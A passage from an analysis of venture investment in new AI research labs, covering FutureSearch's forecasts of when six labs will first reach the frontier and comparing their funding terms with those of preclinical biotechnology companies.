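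A team's value also depends on how many companies want to buy one. Radical thinks the number of likely buyers is shrinking because most of the large cloud companies already have partners. If many neolabs failed at once, they would compete for the same few buyers, who could also easily hire the researchers directly. The protection Leonis describes is therefore weakest when many labs fail together, which is when investors would need it most.

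FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when each of six neolabs will first have a frontier model. A lab that publishes its models meets this standard when one ranks in the top five of a recognised index. A secretive lab, such as Safe Superintelligence, meets it when reporting and independent experts credibly place its model in that class. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each forecast, and "never" means that FutureSearch gave at least a 10% chance that the lab would never have a frontier model.

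| Lab | Median date for a frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

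FutureSearch also forecast each lab's compute, funding and senior hires. Its highest median forecast for compute at the end of 2028 is 0.9 gigawatts, for Thinking Machines, while OpenAI's Stargate programme is heading towards about ten gigawatts. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has a serious model, and concludes that neolab investors must be betting that language models will improve more slowly.

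The later dates are a particular problem for venture funds. A fund that started in 2025 would normally end around 2035, before the median dates for Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs. The fund could still sell its shares earlier at a profit, but only to a buyer willing to bet on the later years.

These forecasts suit some labs better than others. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded, builds models that predict the physical world, so a text leaderboard would barely reflect its success. FutureSearch acknowledges this, and also notes that Discovery Loop mainly uses other companies' models and could benefit as they improve. The forecasts don't measure profit either. FutureSearch says Thinking Machines could become a great business without ever reaching the frontier, and Joshi and his colleagues expect the best returns from labs with specialised data and reliable ways to check results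 in one field. An investor who backs such labs can do well even if language models keep improving, provided the frontier labs don't compete in the same field.

### Comparison with biotechnology

Investors have funded research with poor odds before, most successfully in biotechnology. Etzioni writes that fewer than 10% of drugs not yet in human trials reach the market, and that developing a drug takes about ten years and $1 billion. He also cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the 319 together created over $100 billion for shareholders, net of losses.

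Those companies had already survived long enough to list, so the study leaves out many earlier failures. The study still poses a problem for premise 3. Roughly 80% of the biotechnology companies that listed in 2021 had no revenue, and public shareholders bought their shares knowing that most of the companies would probably fail. Shareholders can evidently accept such odds when a company's whole business is a high-risk bet and they can spread their money across many companies.

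Drug trials have fixed phases, and investors often agree in advance to release the next payment when a company reaches one of them. New AI labs use different tests from one another and usually keep the results private, so an investor cannot easily tell whether a promising result has raised the chance of success from 5% to 25% or only to 6%.

Biotechnology investors also pay much lower prices. *The Preclinical Funding Sweetspot* (Giani, 2026) covers 179 American financings of companies whose drugs had not yet reached human trials. The median valuation before the new money was $32.6 million for the companies that looked weakest and $46 million for those that looked strongest. The median round for the strongest group was more than $150 million, so a company with that group's median valuation and median round would sell new investors about three-quarters of its shares. Flapping Airplanes sold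 about a sixth for $1 billion. The drug investors get most of any gain and enough votes to stop the work, while the neolab's investors get neither.

New AI research labs, or neolabs, have raised money faster than biotechnology companies. Radical's figures imply that neolabs raised about $37 billion in a single year, while EY (2026) puts venture investment in biotechnology at $20.6 billion in 2025.

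Venture investors are attracted by how quickly a successful AI company can earn money. OpenAI went from almost no revenue to more than $10 billion a year within three years of launching ChatGPT, which Etzioni says no biotechnology company has matched. But an approved drug usually has years of patent protection, whereas Joshi and his colleagues write that developers of open models have copied every major advance in AI model design of the past three years. A neolab could therefore start earning money much sooner than a drug company but have much less time to earn it.

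Investors could write their own milestones for AI research. For example, a lab that wants to train models on less data could agree to match a named model using a tenth of the data, at a stated size and by a stated date, before receiving its next payment. This arrangement would suit Flapping Airplanes better than Safe Superintelligence, which has not described its method publicly. Founders who can currently raise a billion dollars without such conditions would also have to accept them.
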